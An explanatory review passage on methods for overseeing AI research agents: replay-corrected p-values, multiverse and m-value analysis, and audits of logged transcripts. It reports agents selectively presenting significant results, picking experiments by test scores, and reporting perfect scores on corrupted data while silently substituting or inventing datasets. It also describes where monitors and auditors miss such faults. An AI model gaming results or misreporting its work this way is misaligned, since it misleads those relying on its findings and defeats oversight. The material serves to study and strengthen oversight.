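If λ is 2, the agent is twice as likely to choose this analysis when the result looks at least this good. If λ is 1, the result does not affect the choice.

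Bayes' rule shows how to use λ. It says that the probability of A given B equals the probability of A, multiplied by the probability of B given A and divided by the probability of B. Here, A is a p-value of u or lower and B is the agent's choice of q:

Pr(p ≤ u | agent chooses q) = Pr(p ≤ u) × Pr(agent chooses q | p ≤ u) / Pr(agent chooses q)

When there is no effect, a properly calibrated p-value is u or lower with probability u. The rest of the right-hand side is λ, so:

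Pr(p ≤ u | agent chooses q) = u × λ

The overseer wants to know the left-hand side, which is how often a result this good would turn up by chance among the datasets on which the agent would report this analysis. The corrected p-value is therefore the reported p-value multiplied by λ.

For example, suppose the reported p-value is 0.03 and λ is 2. Imagine 1,000 datasets with no real effect, and suppose the agent would choose this analysis on 100 of them, or 10%. About 30 of the 1,000 datasets give a p-value of 0.03 or lower. Because λ is 2, the agent chooses the analysis on 20% of those 30, or 6. So 6 of the 100 datasets on which it reports this analysis have a p-value this low, and the corrected p-value is 0.06, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

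To estimate λ, the researchers draw many random subsamples of the data. They run the agent's original script on each one and split the subsamples into two groups by whether the p-value is at least as low as the one the agent reported. They then give the subsamples to fresh copies of the agent with the original prompt, and count how often the copies choose the same analysis in each group.

They applied this to the Card and Krueger data, which cover 410 fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and Pennsylvania before and after New Jersey raised its minimum wage. They asked GPT-6-Luna for the most statistically compelling finding it could justify. It reported that the increase had raised employment by about three workers per restaurant (p = 0.025). Fresh copies of the model chose the same analysis in 12.6% of the favourable subsamples and 7.2% of the others. That makes λ about 1.72 and the corrected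 p-value 0.043. The estimate of λ is uncertain, and the upper bound for the corrected p-value was 0.052, so the finding was no longer significant under the researchers' stricter test.

On the same data, Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose its original analysis about 90% of the time whether or not the subsample was favourable, so λ was 1.00. It declined to lead with the most compelling result in nearly all of its sessions.

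### Agents looking for effects that do not exist

Sonnet 5.5 was less careful in a test by Gunsilius and colleagues, who simulated 100 datasets from an imaginary employment programme with 2,000 participants. The programme had no effect on any of the nine outcomes, such as earnings and health, which were each measured after 6 and 12 months. The prompt asked for "one compelling, defensible finding" to motivate the next study. It invited the agent to explore the data, but also to explain its choice and discuss how exploratory the finding was.

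| Agent | Reports with a significant main finding |
|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% |

An agent that fixed its analysis in advance would have reported a significant finding about 5% of the time. The prompt practically asked for a search, so these figures do not measure how often agents mislead people who ask a narrower question. But the request is an ordinary one, and a manager could easily make it without realising that the p-value in the answer would mean almost nothing.

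The agents often tried to correct for their own searching. The usual way is to count the tests and demand stronger evidence when there are more. On the Card and Krueger data, GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 tests and raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70, whereas the replay method raised it only to 0.053. The agent's count was an unreliable basis for a correction because it ranged from 6 to 194 when fresh copies analysed subsamples of the same data. Such a correction should also cover every analysis the agent might have reported if the data had been different, and the copies reported 129 different ones. In the simulation, most agents corrected nearly all their significant findings somewhere in the report, but none gave the corrected p-value as the main result.

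The replay correction worked much better. The next table shows, for GPT-6-Luna, how often the result was significant before and after correction. In the second row, the researchers used data from three published studies but assigned the treatment at random after the fact, so it could not have had an effect. The last column shows a test of the right outcome specified in advance.

| Data | Agent's own p-value | After correction | Test specified in advance |
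|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, no effect | 98.0% | 5.1% | – |
| Real, no effect | 97.1% | 5.9% | – |
| Simulated, employment up 6.2 points | 100% | 49.5% | 78.8% |
| Simulated, employment up 9.6 points | 100% | 87.9% | 99.0% |

The correction reduced false alarms to about 5%, the rate the threshold is meant to allow. But it missed half of the smaller real effects, while a test specified in advance missed about a fifth. The test specified in advance had an advantage in this comparison, because whoever wrote it already knew that the programme would affect employment after 12 months. If they had chosen to test debt instead, they would have found nothing. An overseer who knows which outcome matters should therefore commit to it in advance. The correction is more useful when nobody knows which outcome to test.

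The researchers also checked the method against a known answer by telling agents how to choose which result to report. One rule was to report a particular regression if it was negative and significant, and otherwise the most negative alternative. Under that rule, the correction raised a p-value from 0.026 to 0.366, close to the exact answer of 0.350.

### What the correction assumes and what it costs

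The correction takes a lot of computation because each replay is a complete run of the agent. The simulations used 240 or 640 replays for each result, and the Card and Krueger analysis used 3,000. The agent takes much longer to choose an analysis than the finished script takes to run, up to 157,000 times as long in some of the experiments.

The method works only if fresh copies of the agent choose the same analysis reasonably often. In 19 of the 99 usable simulated datasets without an effect, none of the copies did, so the researchers could not estimate λ and treated the results as not significant. A broad prompt such as "find me something interesting" makes a repeat of the same analysis less likely, because the agent has so many to choose from.

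The method also assumes that results influence the agent's choice at least as strongly in the subsamples as in the full dataset. This assumption may fail when subsamples are small, and in most of the experiments they contained about a tenth of the data. A pattern that influences the agent's choice in 2,000 records may not be visible in 200, and the method would then underestimate λ. More replays would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this bias. The data must also consist of independent units, such as people or whole countries, so the method does not yet cover a single long series of stock prices.

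Gunsilius and colleagues also assume that the agent's code works and that the agent describes its analysis truthfully. They call this assumption "trust your agent" and suggest that a stronger model should check the descriptions when the analyst is weak. The eye study gives some reason for caution, because the agent's code there did not always match its written plan.

The user must still commit to a prompt before seeing the results. If a user reads a disappointing answer, rewrites the prompt and tries again, the replays will start from the final prompt and won't reflect the selection that came before it, so the overseer also needs a record of the earlier prompts.

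Even a perfect correction applies only to the analysis the agent reported. Suppose an agent compares only the workers who stayed, whatever the data look like. Then λ is 1 and the p-value needs no correction, but the overseer still does not know that counting everyone would have reversed the result.

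## The view that every defensible analysis should be reported

An analyst who commits to one analysis, or corrects its p-value for selection, still gives the overseer only one result. Supporters of multiverse analysis want the analyst to run every defensible specification and report the whole distribution of results, so that the overseer can see which choices the conclusion depends on.

### How to build a multiverse

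Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman, in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, trace the name "multiverse" to a 2016 reanalysis that Gelman co-wrote. It used data from the study of menstrual cycles and voting that he and Loken had given as an example of forking paths. That study claimed that fertility affects politics and religiosity differently in single women than in women in relationships. The reanalysis first listed the choices involved in preparing the data and the reasonable options for each, many of which the original researchers had used in other papers.

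| Fork | Options |
|---|---|
| Which days of the cycle count as high and low fertility | 5 |
| How to predict the start of the next period | 3 |
| Who counts as single | 3 |
| Whether to exclude women with unusual cycle lengths, and by which measure | 3 |
| Whether to exclude women who were unsure of their dates | 2 |

Combining the options gives 5 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 270 versions of the dataset, but some combinations are incoherent. For example, it makes little sense to exclude women based on the cycle length they reported and then use a different, calculated length to predict their next period. The researchers dropped such combinations, ran the same test on each of the remaining 210 versions, and plotted the p-values.

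The original study reported an effect on voting with a p-value of 0.004, but only 46% of the 210 versions in the multiverse gave a significant result. For religiosity in a smaller sample, the original p-value was 0.012, but just 7 of 120 versions were significant. The exercise also showed that one survey answer, "dating or involved with only one partner", could describe a single woman or a woman in a relationship. For some outcomes, much of the variation between versions came from how the analyst classified that answer, a choice that a clearer question would have made unnecessary.

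*Multicurious* (Short, Breznau and colleagues, 2026), a guide to the method, recommends deciding whether the specifications are equivalent as well as defensible. Counting everyone and counting only stayers can both be reasonable, but they answer different questions about the company's course, so mixing them in a single distribution would exaggerate the uncertainty about either question. Researchers often disagree about which specifications to include.

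### One test for the whole curve

The usual plot of a multiverse is the specification curve, which Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson proposed in *Specification Curve* (2015). It shows the estimates as dots, sorted from lowest to highest, above a grid that marks the choices behind each one. If all the low estimates share an option, the reader can see it at once.

Their main example was a published claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people, supposedly because people take them less seriously. The journal had printed four letters objecting to the researchers' analysis of the data. Simonsohn and his co-authors identified 1,728 reasonable specifications. The estimates ran from one fewer death to 12 more, and 37 were statistically significant.

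The 37 significant results are hard to judge because all 1,728 tests use the same hurricanes. If the tests were independent, chance alone would produce about 86 significant results (5% of 1,728). To account for the overlap, the researchers shuffled the names at random among the hurricanes, which breaks any link between names and deaths, and ran all 1,728 specifications again. They did this 500 times. At least 37 specifications were significant in 425 of the shuffled datasets, which gives a p-value of 0.85 for the curve as a whole and means the real names did no better than random ones.

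They also tested two claims from an experiment in which researchers had sent employers fictitious CVs under different names.

| Claim | Specifications | Significant in the predicted direction | p-value for that number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricanes with feminine names kill more people | 1,728 | 37 | 0.85 |
| Applicants with distinctively Black names get fewer calls back | 90 | 85 | below 0.002 |
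| They also gain less from having a better CV | 90 | 13 | 0.16 |

The shuffling also shows that agreement in direction among most specifications can mean little, because specifications that share data tend to err in the same direction. For the hurricanes, 1,704 of the 1,728 estimates (98.6%) were in the predicted direction, yet the p-value for that share was 0.156. In the CV experiment, all 90 estimates showed fewer calls for Black applicants, but the p-value was 0.125 because about a quarter of the shuffled datasets also had all 90 estimates on one side, and the researchers counted such ties as half.

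The joint test checks only whether the data are compatible with no effect at all. If the course changed who stayed at the company, a curve built only from comparisons among those who stayed could easily pass the test with enough data, even if the course taught nobody anything.

### The case against choosing just one

Simonsohn and colleagues argue that when valid analyses lead to different conclusions, a traditional preregistered plan commits the researcher blindly to one of them, whereas a specification curve shows what the conclusion depends on. A researcher can also combine the two by preregistering the whole curve, and Short and colleagues recommend that researchers record in advance how they chose the specifications.

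Reporting a whole curve also leaves less room for undetected selection. A researcher who wants a particular answer can easily pick one convenient specification out of 1,728, but choosing all 1,728 to favor that answer would be harder to hide. Selection is still possible, and Rohrer and colleagues warn that researchers may leave out a multiverse that does not support their conclusion.

The main practical objection used to be the work involved. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) notes that human teams in another project spent an average of 13 active days reproducing an article and checking its robustness. In their own earlier test on ten papers, Gao and Xiao needed only hours of agent time and tens of dollars per paper. Five of those ten papers had described a result as robust when their own data did not support this.

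The larger project covered 324 finance and accounting papers that use natural experiments, events such as a new law that affect some firms and not others. The median paper involved 26 choices with 215 options between them. One AI agent rated the options, built a grid from the four to eight most important choices, and fixed the grid before any agent estimated an alternative. The agents estimated 62,409 specifications in total.

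On average, 68% of a paper's specifications had the published sign, but only 25% had both the published sign and a p-value below 0.10. For 23% of the claims, no specification met both conditions. Random signs would match about half the time on average, so 68% is better than chance, but not by a wide margin.

These results do not show that three quarters of the findings are false. The agents had to rebuild the data for almost every paper, often from newer versions of the databases, and they reproduced only 42% of the main estimates. On average, 41% of specifications supported the claims they could reproduce, compared with 14% for the rest, so some of the apparent fragility probably comes from failed reconstruction. Gao and Xiao also note that a true effect can lose significance under options that add noise, and that no study is likely to hold in every defensible specification.

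The grids are more useful for finding out what a result depends on. In 16% of the claims, a single choice decided the result. At least half of the specifications supported the claim under one option, and at most a tenth did under another. An overseer who knows this can concentrate on that choice. Among claims the agents could reproduce, the paper's own specification supported the claim 81% of the time when tested with the grid's method of inference. That fell to 64% when one choice was changed and to 47% when three or more were. Selective reporting would produce this decline, but so would choosing the design best suited to the data.

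Lists of forks are also never complete. Simonsohn and colleagues admit that nobody can think of every reasonable specification in one sitting. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) extracted 1,120 decisions from 207 of the AI analyses in the experiment by Bertran and colleagues, and found that 33% of the decisions fit none of the 21 types on a fixed list.

### The m-value

An overseer often has only one reported result and suspects that the analyst picked it. For this situation, Miao and colleagues propose the m-value, short for "multiverse value", which measures how unusual the reported result is among the results of other possible analyses of the same data.

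To calculate it, take a large set of specifications that have passed a methodological review. Find the share whose results are at or below the reported result and the share whose results are at or above it. The m-value is twice the smaller share:

m = 2 × min(share at or below the claim, share at or above the claim)

Suppose the company's analyst reports that training raised the pass rate by 12 points, and 1,000 specifications have passed the review. If 25 of them show a rise of 12 points or more, the smaller share is 2.5%, which is doubled to give an m-value of 0.05. The doubling allows for results equally extreme in the other direction, as in a two-sided p-value. A result at the median of the distribution has an m-value of 1.

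The p-value measures how often new data would give such an extreme result under the same analysis if there were no effect, while the m-value measures how often a different analysis of the same data would give such an extreme result. Calculating the m-value requires no assumption about whether the effect exists, so a small m-value is not evidence for or against an effect.

A result's p-value and m-value can differ greatly. One team in the immigration experiment reported a negative estimate 12.2 standard errors from zero. Its p-value was practically zero, so under the team's model the result was very unlikely to be due to sampling error. Its m-value was 0.03, because only about 1.5% of the specifications in the comparison set produced results at least that negative.

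Miao and colleagues prove that if an analyst draws a specification at random from the comparison set, every m-value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. One such analyst in twenty will therefore get an m-value below 0.05 without having chosen the specification for its result. An m-value is also an estimate. With 1,000 independent specifications, an m-value of 0.05 has a standard error of about 0.01. The uncertainty is larger when the same agents produce specifications in batches, so Miao and colleagues resample whole runs to calculate it.

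### A map of 4,392 analyses

Miao and colleagues build the comparison set with a procedure called Agentic Bootstrap. An ordinary bootstrap draws new samples from the data to see how much an estimate varies. Agentic Bootstrap instead uses AI agents to draw new analyses, so nobody has to list every possible analytic choice beforehand.

Sixty copies of Claude Code analysed whether immigration affects support for the welfare state. Their instructions described a third of them as favourable to immigration and a third as opposed to it, and gave the rest no stated view. Agents with opposing beliefs tended to report opposing results, so using both covers more of the possible analyses. Each agent worked through ten rounds, fitting ten models in each and logging all of them. An AI agent then repaired faulty statistical inference where it could, and a second, running on another company's model, rejected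 specifications with serious errors, leaving 4,392 of roughly 6,000.

Of these, 71% had a negative estimate. In the median estimate, a rise of one percentage point in the immigrant share of the population went with a small fall, 0.17 percentage points, in support for social programmes. The middle 95% of the test statistics ran from −5.3 to 2.9. Values beyond about 2 in either direction are significant, so the same data could yield a strongly significant fall or a significant rise. The middle 95% of effect estimates covered a range about 2.8 times as wide as the typical confidence interval of a single analysis.

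That ratio depends on how the agents worked. Their instructions were to vary the outcome, the immigration measure, the sample, the period and the controls, and not to settle on one approach early. Agents left to choose one preferred analysis might have produced more similar results. The range also combines answers to different questions. Specifications that used the stock of immigrants were far more likely to give negative results, and those that used the flow were more likely to give positive ones. Engzell had criticised this ambiguity in the original experiment.

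The choices behind a specification predicted the direction of its result well. Given one positive and one negative specification, a machine-learning model identified which was which about 92% of the time. In the human experiment, the coded choices had explained very little of the variation between estimates, perhaps partly because there were too few teams to study combinations of choices. But many of the agents' specifications were close variants of each other. Although the researchers tested the model on specifications it was not trained on, its training data probably included near copies of them, which would make the task easier.

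The whole map cost about $100, and one map can serve for every claim about the same question and data.

### Human results at the edges

Miao and colleagues used the map to calculate m-values for 897 specifications from 42 of the human teams. If the teams had drawn their analyses at random from the agents' distribution, 5% would have had an m-value below 0.05. The actual share was 13.5%, and it was 40% among statistically significant human results. Significant results naturally lie closer to the edges of a distribution centred near zero, but only 16.7% of the agents' own significant results had m-values that low. Miao and colleagues consider the excess consistent with substantial selective reporting.

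However, other differences between the teams and the agents could also have produced it. The agents' specifications had been reviewed and repaired, while the teams' were compared as reported. Suppose a team's estimate is three standard errors below zero, well inside the agents' range. If a faulty method halved the team's standard error, the test statistic would become −6 and the result would land in the extreme tail. The team could have made this mistake in the only analysis it ran.

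About a fifth of the human specifications also used types of model that the agents had never used. Since the 42 teams contributed an average of 21 specifications each, a few teams with unusual methods could account for many of the 121 or so extreme results. The excess shows that the human analyses differed from the agents', but it is much weaker evidence that the teams hid results they disliked.

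Miao and colleagues rebuilt the map with Codex to check whether the m-values depended on the AI system. The two versions agreed on whether m was below 0.05 for 93% of the human results. This agreement is good, but much of it could arise by chance, because most results were not extreme on either map. Two systems that each flagged 13.5% of the results at random would agree about 77% of the time.

The two sets of m-values also had a rank correlation of 0.93, which is a weaker check. Two symmetric distributions with the same centre rank the human results identically, even when one is twice as wide and so flags far fewer of them. Neither comparison shows what would happen if the agents had different instructions. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that the m-value depends on the personas, prompts and software used to produce it, and they want researchers to report all of these with it.

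### A share of analyses is not a probability of truth

A result can be common in a multiverse simply because the options that lead to it have more variants, so the 71% does not mean there is a 71% chance that immigration reduces support for the welfare state. Rohrer and colleagues call this misreading the "illusion of probability".

Suppose 90% of specifications that use the stock of immigrants give negative estimates, compared with 30% of those that use the flow. If 70% of the specifications use the stock and 30% use the flow, 72% will give negative estimates (0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 30%). If 30% use the stock and 70% use the flow, only 48% will. A verdict based on the majority would therefore change even though the data are the same.

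Rohrer and colleagues describe a stricter alternative, treating every result in the multiverse as possible. This avoids counting votes among specifications, but it makes sense only if every specification is justified, because a single bad one can widen the range of possible answers. It also makes firm conclusions rare, which is why researchers tend to dislike it.

A typical result can also be wrong. Imagine that 975 of 1,000 specifications for the company's data compare only workers who stayed, and all show a rise in the pass rate, while the other 25 count everyone and all show a fall. The 25 are the right analyses for an employer who wants to know how many qualified staff the course will produce. Yet each of them has an m-value of 0.05 or less, while a result from the middle of the other 975 looks normal. A methodological review might not prevent this, since Montgomery and colleagues found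 the same kind of mistake in nearly half of the published experiments they examined.

For the same reason, the best analysis of a dataset may be unusual. A specialist who knows that a variable is unreliable, or that a standard method fails on this kind of data, will reach results that few general-purpose agents reproduce.

### What a low m-value can tell an overseer

A low m-value is a good reason to ask questions about a result. If an AI analyst tries hundreds of specifications and reports the largest effect, its result will usually lie near the edge of a well-built distribution. The overseer can look up which choices put it there and ask the analyst to justify them. If the analyst can explain, for example, why a variable is unreliable, the result may deserve more trust than the typical one.

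A high m-value offers less reassurance. On the immigration map, a test statistic of −2.1 is statistically significant and lies well inside the range from −5.3 to 2.9. An analyst who wanted a significant negative result could try one model after another, stop at −2.1 and get an unremarkable m-value. The measure detects results that are extreme compared with other analyses, and a selective analyst does not need an extreme result when the dataset tends to give the desired answer.

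How strict the measure is also depends on the comparison set. Adding agents with strong opposing views, or telling the agents to explore more broadly, will generally widen the distribution, so a result that was in the tail may no longer be there. An analyst who builds the comparison set after seeing the result can exploit this, so the overseer or another independent party should set the procedure beforehand.

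An m-value cannot show what the analyst did. Rohrer and colleagues write that "the multiverse is not forensic," because it does not require a record of which analyses anyone ran. This is convenient when no such record exists, but identical reports get the same m-value even if the analysts arrived at them differently.

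## The view that analytic choices should be recorded and audited

An overseer can compare a reported result with thousands of other analyses and still not know how the analyst reached it. The most direct remedy is to record the whole analysis and have someone check the record. This was hardly practical with human researchers, who rarely write down the models they try and then discard. An AI agent works by sending commands to a computer, so software can save every command automatically.

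### What reviewers miss in a finished report

Miao and colleagues tested how much a reviewer can catch in finished analyses. They gave 160 agents opposing beliefs on four topics: immigration's effect on support for welfare, coffee and health, social media and teenagers' mental health, and gut bacteria and body weight. Each agent fitted 100 models and chose one to report. Another agent repaired faulty statistics, and Codex then judged whether each analysis contained an error serious enough to make the estimate untrustworthy. Codex passed 137 of the 160 analyses (86%). Pass rates did not differ significantly between agents with opposing beliefs, although those agents tended to reach different conclusions.

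Human reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics then judged 40 of the analyses, without knowing that AI agents had produced them. Three people reviewed each analysis, and 31 of the 40 got a pass from at least two of them. The reviewers often disagreed about which analyses were sound, so whether an analysis passes depends a good deal on who reviews it. On a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, the score was 0.30 between pairs of human reviewers and 0.52 between the AI reviewer and the human majority.

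The main problem was that the reviewers could not tell whether the agent had picked its specification for the result. They saw a summary of the specification's outcome, sample, controls and model, which is about as much as a published article contains, but they did not see the other 99 models. Better reviewers with the same information could not have solved this problem.

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, measured how much an auditor gains from seeing the rest of the record. They studied two "AI scientist" systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, which plan and run experiments and write up the results as a paper. The experiments were in machine learning, where researchers are supposed to use the held-out data, called a test set, only once. Choosing which results to report by their test scores is a form of selective reporting.

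To see whether the systems used test scores to pick experiments, Luo and colleagues took five candidate experiments from each project and reversed their test scores, so that the candidate with the worst results during development had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 never chose that candidate with the original scores, but chose it 49% of the time with the reversed ones. For Agent Laboratory, the share rose from 1% to 10%. Someone reading only the final paper would see a good test score but no sign that the system had used it to pick the experiment.

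The papers also sometimes left out changes to the data. In one test, the researchers secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so a legitimate score would have been about 80% or 70% at best. The AI Scientist v2 reported a perfect score in three of 20 runs. The researchers found that it had often used a small part of the data or made up a new dataset, sometimes without saying so in the paper.

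Luo and colleagues then asked an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to look for four kinds of fault. For each kind, they gave it 200 projects, half of which contained the fault. The table shows how many faulty projects it caught and how many sound ones it wrongly flagged.

| Fault | Paper only: caught | Paper only: false alarms | With logs and code: caught | With logs and code: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
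| Choosing unsuitable test datasets | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Letting test data into development | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Misusing performance measures | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Selective reporting | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |

The auditor did hardly better than chance when it had only the paper. Adding the logs and code doubled its detection of selective reporting, with almost no increase in false alarms.

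The false alarms would still be a serious problem, because any given fault is probably absent from most submissions. Suppose 100 of 1,000 papers have a particular fault. At the study's average rates, the auditor would catch 78 of them and wrongly flag 270 of the other 900, so fewer than a quarter of the papers it flagged would have the fault. Newer models may do better, but the researchers planted some of the faults and edited the logs to match, so the evidence was always there to find.

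### What the record should contain

For the company with the training course, a useful record might look like this invented log.

| Time | What the agent did | Result | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02 | Compared everyone | 48% with training, 52% without | The question is about all the workers |
| 10:05 | Compared only those who stayed | 60% with training, 54.7% without | People who left have no test score |
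| 10:09 | Wrote that training raises the pass rate | – | The second comparison uses real scores |

The final script would contain only the second comparison, but the log shows that the agent saw an unfavourable result first. An overseer can then ask for both results, whatever the agent's motive.

The record should also include the code and the data version behind each row, the full output (including errors and warnings), and the prompts. Bertran and colleagues argue that researchers should disclose the exact prompts "on par with code and data". In their own experiment, one prompt told agents to search for the analysis that most favoured the hypothesis and not to mention this in the report. If an agent obeyed, a reader could learn about the search only from the prompt.

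A record of the agent's plan helps less if the plan is vague. Alizadeh and colleagues read the plans and conclusions from their immigration experiment, including runs in which the prompt asked for the defensible result closest to the hypothesis. With that prompt, Claude Code planned less explicitly but did not relax the criteria it had stated. An overseer who only checked whether each conclusion followed its plan could easily have found nothing wrong.

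Some developers build the record into the research system. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe such a system in *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*. It stores the source of each idea, every revision of the design, and a "validation contract" that lists the code, comparisons and files each stage must produce. When they audited its work on three tasks, between 3.6% and 16.7% of claims did not match what the system had tested. The rates were lower than for three other systems, but record-keeping did not prevent every misstatement.

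*Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) recommends privacy controls and a way to detect tampering with records wherever the stakes are high. A common way to detect tampering is to compute a digital fingerprint of the record, a short code that changes if anyone edits the contents. However, a fingerprint cannot reveal an analysis that the user ran on another computer and never logged. To detect that, the overseer needs to control access to the data.

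### An auditor that reads the whole transcript

Bertran and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit the full transcript of each of their 4,946 runs, including all commands, outputs and code. It scored 13 aspects of each analysis, such as whether the agent had estimated the right quantity and whether the conclusion matched the evidence, and passed 3,303 runs (67%).

The next table shows the percentage of runs it rejected under three of the five prompts. The two confirmation-seeking prompts asked the agent to look for support for the hypothesis, and the stronger one told it to make this its primary objective.

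| Analyst model | Neutral prompt | Confirmation-seeking | Strongly confirmation-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29 | 39 | 32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 41 | 48 |
| Qwen3 235B | 19 | 33 | 57 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 29 | 82 | 84 |
| All models | 23 | 53 | 57 |

Prompts that merely called the hypothesis plausible or implausible barely affected the rejection rate (22% and 21%). The auditor was therefore responding more to how the agents worked, or to the instruction to search, than to what they expected to find. Its comments mentioned overstated conclusions and searching through specifications far more often for the confirmation-seeking runs.

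Auditing reduced the effect of the prompt but did not remove it. Even under the strongest prompt, the auditor passed 43% of runs, and those runs still supported the hypothesis more often than runs with other prompts did. In fewer than 1% of analyses, the agent got the direction wrong, for instance by reporting support for a hypothesis when its estimate pointed the other way. The auditor did not reliably catch these simple mistakes, so Bertran and colleagues wrote a few lines of code to compare the sign of each estimate with the prediction.

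Sonnet 4.5 was also one of the four analysts, and it rejected 18% of its own runs, compared with 26% to 48% of the other models' runs. Sonnet may have done better work, or it may have been lenient towards analyses that resembled what it would have done. Rejection rates from a single auditor are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

A more basic limitation is that an auditor that judges each run separately can't detect selection between runs. A user could start 30 runs with a neutral prompt, keep the one with the best result and delete the rest. The remaining transcript might be flawless, because the selection happened outside it. The record therefore has to cover every run on the dataset, including those the user abandoned.

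### Rebuilding the forks from the code

When no such record exists, an overseer may still have the final scripts. *ForkSCOPE*, a system from researchers at Columbia University, uses AI models to infer analysts' choices from their scripts. It can find decision points that nobody thought to list, because it does not start from a fixed list.

First, it labels every line of each script as a decision, such as dropping certain records, or as something else, such as drawing a chart. It links each decision to any sentence in the report that describes it. Next, it groups decisions that are described differently but could be swapped without changing what the analysis did. Finally, it groups competing options into forks. Two decisions belong to different forks if a competent analyst could sensibly make both in the same script, such as adjusting for age and dropping players with missing data. Treating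 skin tone as a continuous scale and splitting it into two groups are options in the same fork, unless the second is only a robustness check.

The researchers applied this to the soccer question, using 204 of the AI analyses from Bertran and colleagues' experiment and those of the 19 human teams that had shared a script. They found 3,946 decisions, which they grouped into 777 options and 317 forks. Most forks came up in only a few analyses. Seventeen were contested and came up in at least a quarter of the analyses.

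Comparing the written reports with the scripts also showed how much the reports leave out. The system recovered about 64% of the decisions in the AI analyses from the text alone, and about 53% of those in the human ones. When a report did mention a decision, the description matched the code 92% of the time for AI and 85% for humans. The AI reports were better documented by these measures, though 19 human teams are too few for a firm comparison.

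Between 7% and 9% of decisions were "silent", meaning the code carried them out but the report did not refer to them. This is much lower than the share missing from the text-only reconstruction, probably because a vague sentence can be matched to a decision without giving enough detail to reconstruct it. For example, "We adjusted for player characteristics" clearly refers to a line of code that adjusts for age, height and position, but a reader without the code would not know which characteristics the analyst used.

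The silent share is also uncertain, because it roughly doubled when the researchers used a different AI model to read the analyses. They have not established which figure is more accurate.

They then estimated which forks were linked to the AI analyses' verdicts. Together, 36 forks accounted for 49% of the variation in whether a run supported the hypothesis. The largest contribution, 11 percentage points, came from how the analyst calculated standard errors. This makes sense because standard errors help determine whether a result counts as significant, as they did among the human teams. The choice of regression model and estimator contributed 4 points, as did the treatment of player-referee pairs with no skin-tone rating.

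The evidence for the two smaller contributions is weak. Their p-values were 0.018 and 0.037, and among 36 forks we would expect one or two to fall below 0.05 by chance. The analysts' choices were also correlated, so the effect of one can look like the effect of another. In runs held back for testing, the forks explained only 29% of the variation in verdicts and 8% of the variation in effect size.

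An auditor can use such a map to question one step without rejecting the whole analysis. If the verdict depends on the standard errors, the auditor can first check how an agent calculated them. The map could also help someone pick the options that give a desired answer, so the researchers designed their viewer to show which choices matter but not the direction in which each option moves the result.

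But *ForkSCOPE* reads only the finished script and report, so it can reveal choices the report omitted but not a model the agent ran and then deleted.

### Too much to read

A complete record may run to millions of lines, and an overseer who receives it without help may learn less from it than from a short report. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* holds that a record is useful only if it helps reviewers work faster or find more unsupported claims.

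In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) ran tests of this kind on a research system they had built. The system saves each question, result and code version in an organised structure that an AI auditor can search. The researchers altered 25 of 50 claims from a report on classifying stars to make the results look better. They repeated this with different sets of claims, and with two other AI systems that kept less organised records.

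They scored the auditor with F1, which combines the share of altered claims it caught with the share of its accusations that were correct, and has a maximum of 1. The auditor scored 0.965 with DiscoveryAgent's records and 0.268 with the report alone. It also did worse with the other two systems' records, even when they contained the evidence. One report had dropped a warning that the system had used the same data to choose and evaluate a model. All three auditors missed the omission because the relevant facts were spread across separate experiments.

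The researchers also gave eight people an hour to find errors in a paper. Four had the paper and the code. The other four also had the full records and an AI auditor they could question about those records.

| | Paper and code | Paper, code, records and AI auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 21 | 33 |
| Problems that matched a planted error | 1 | 14 |
| Different planted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.5 |

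The difference is large, but each group had only four people. The second group also had both the records and the AI auditor, so the experiment cannot show how much each one helped. Help from AI does not always improve a review. *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) compared teams that assessed the reproducibility of social science research, and the AI-assisted teams did no better than the human-only teams.

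The planted errors were also well suited to an audit, because each one contradicted something in the code or the logs. Selective reporting often doesn't contradict the record. At the company, the statement "the pass rate among those who stayed was 60% with training" would match the record exactly, so the auditor would have to notice that another row matters too.

Still, an auditor did find a real fault in Queen and colleagues' system, which had downloaded test data it was supposed to avoid. The auditor identified the round of work in which this had happened. The researchers then restored the project to its state before that point, blocked the download and reran the later rounds.

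### Auditors that share the analyst's blind spots

If an AI auditor has learned the same habits as the analyst, it may accept the analyst's mistakes. One response is to use an auditor model from another company. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) tested this on code. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote short programs, and an OpenAI model checked them without seeing the hidden tests that decided whether they were correct. All the programs had already passed visible tests, so any remaining defects were relatively hard to spot.

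A single reading by the auditor caught 10.7% of the defective programs. Over eight readings it caught 30.0%, while wrongly flagging 16.0% of the correct ones. If each reading had an independent 10.7% chance of catching each defective program, eight readings would have caught about 60% (1 − 0.893⁸). The actual figure is half that because the auditor kept missing many of the same defects. An overseer who has one auditor reread a transcript will find fewer new problems with each reading.

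The experiment does not settle whether an auditor from another company is better. A stronger model from the same company as the one that wrote the programs caught far fewer defects than the OpenAI model, but it flagged only 3.3% of correct programs. When Dong counted every concern the auditors raised, including minor ones, the stronger model caught more defects than the OpenAI model (59% against 35%). The difference may therefore come from how readily each model rates a fault as serious.

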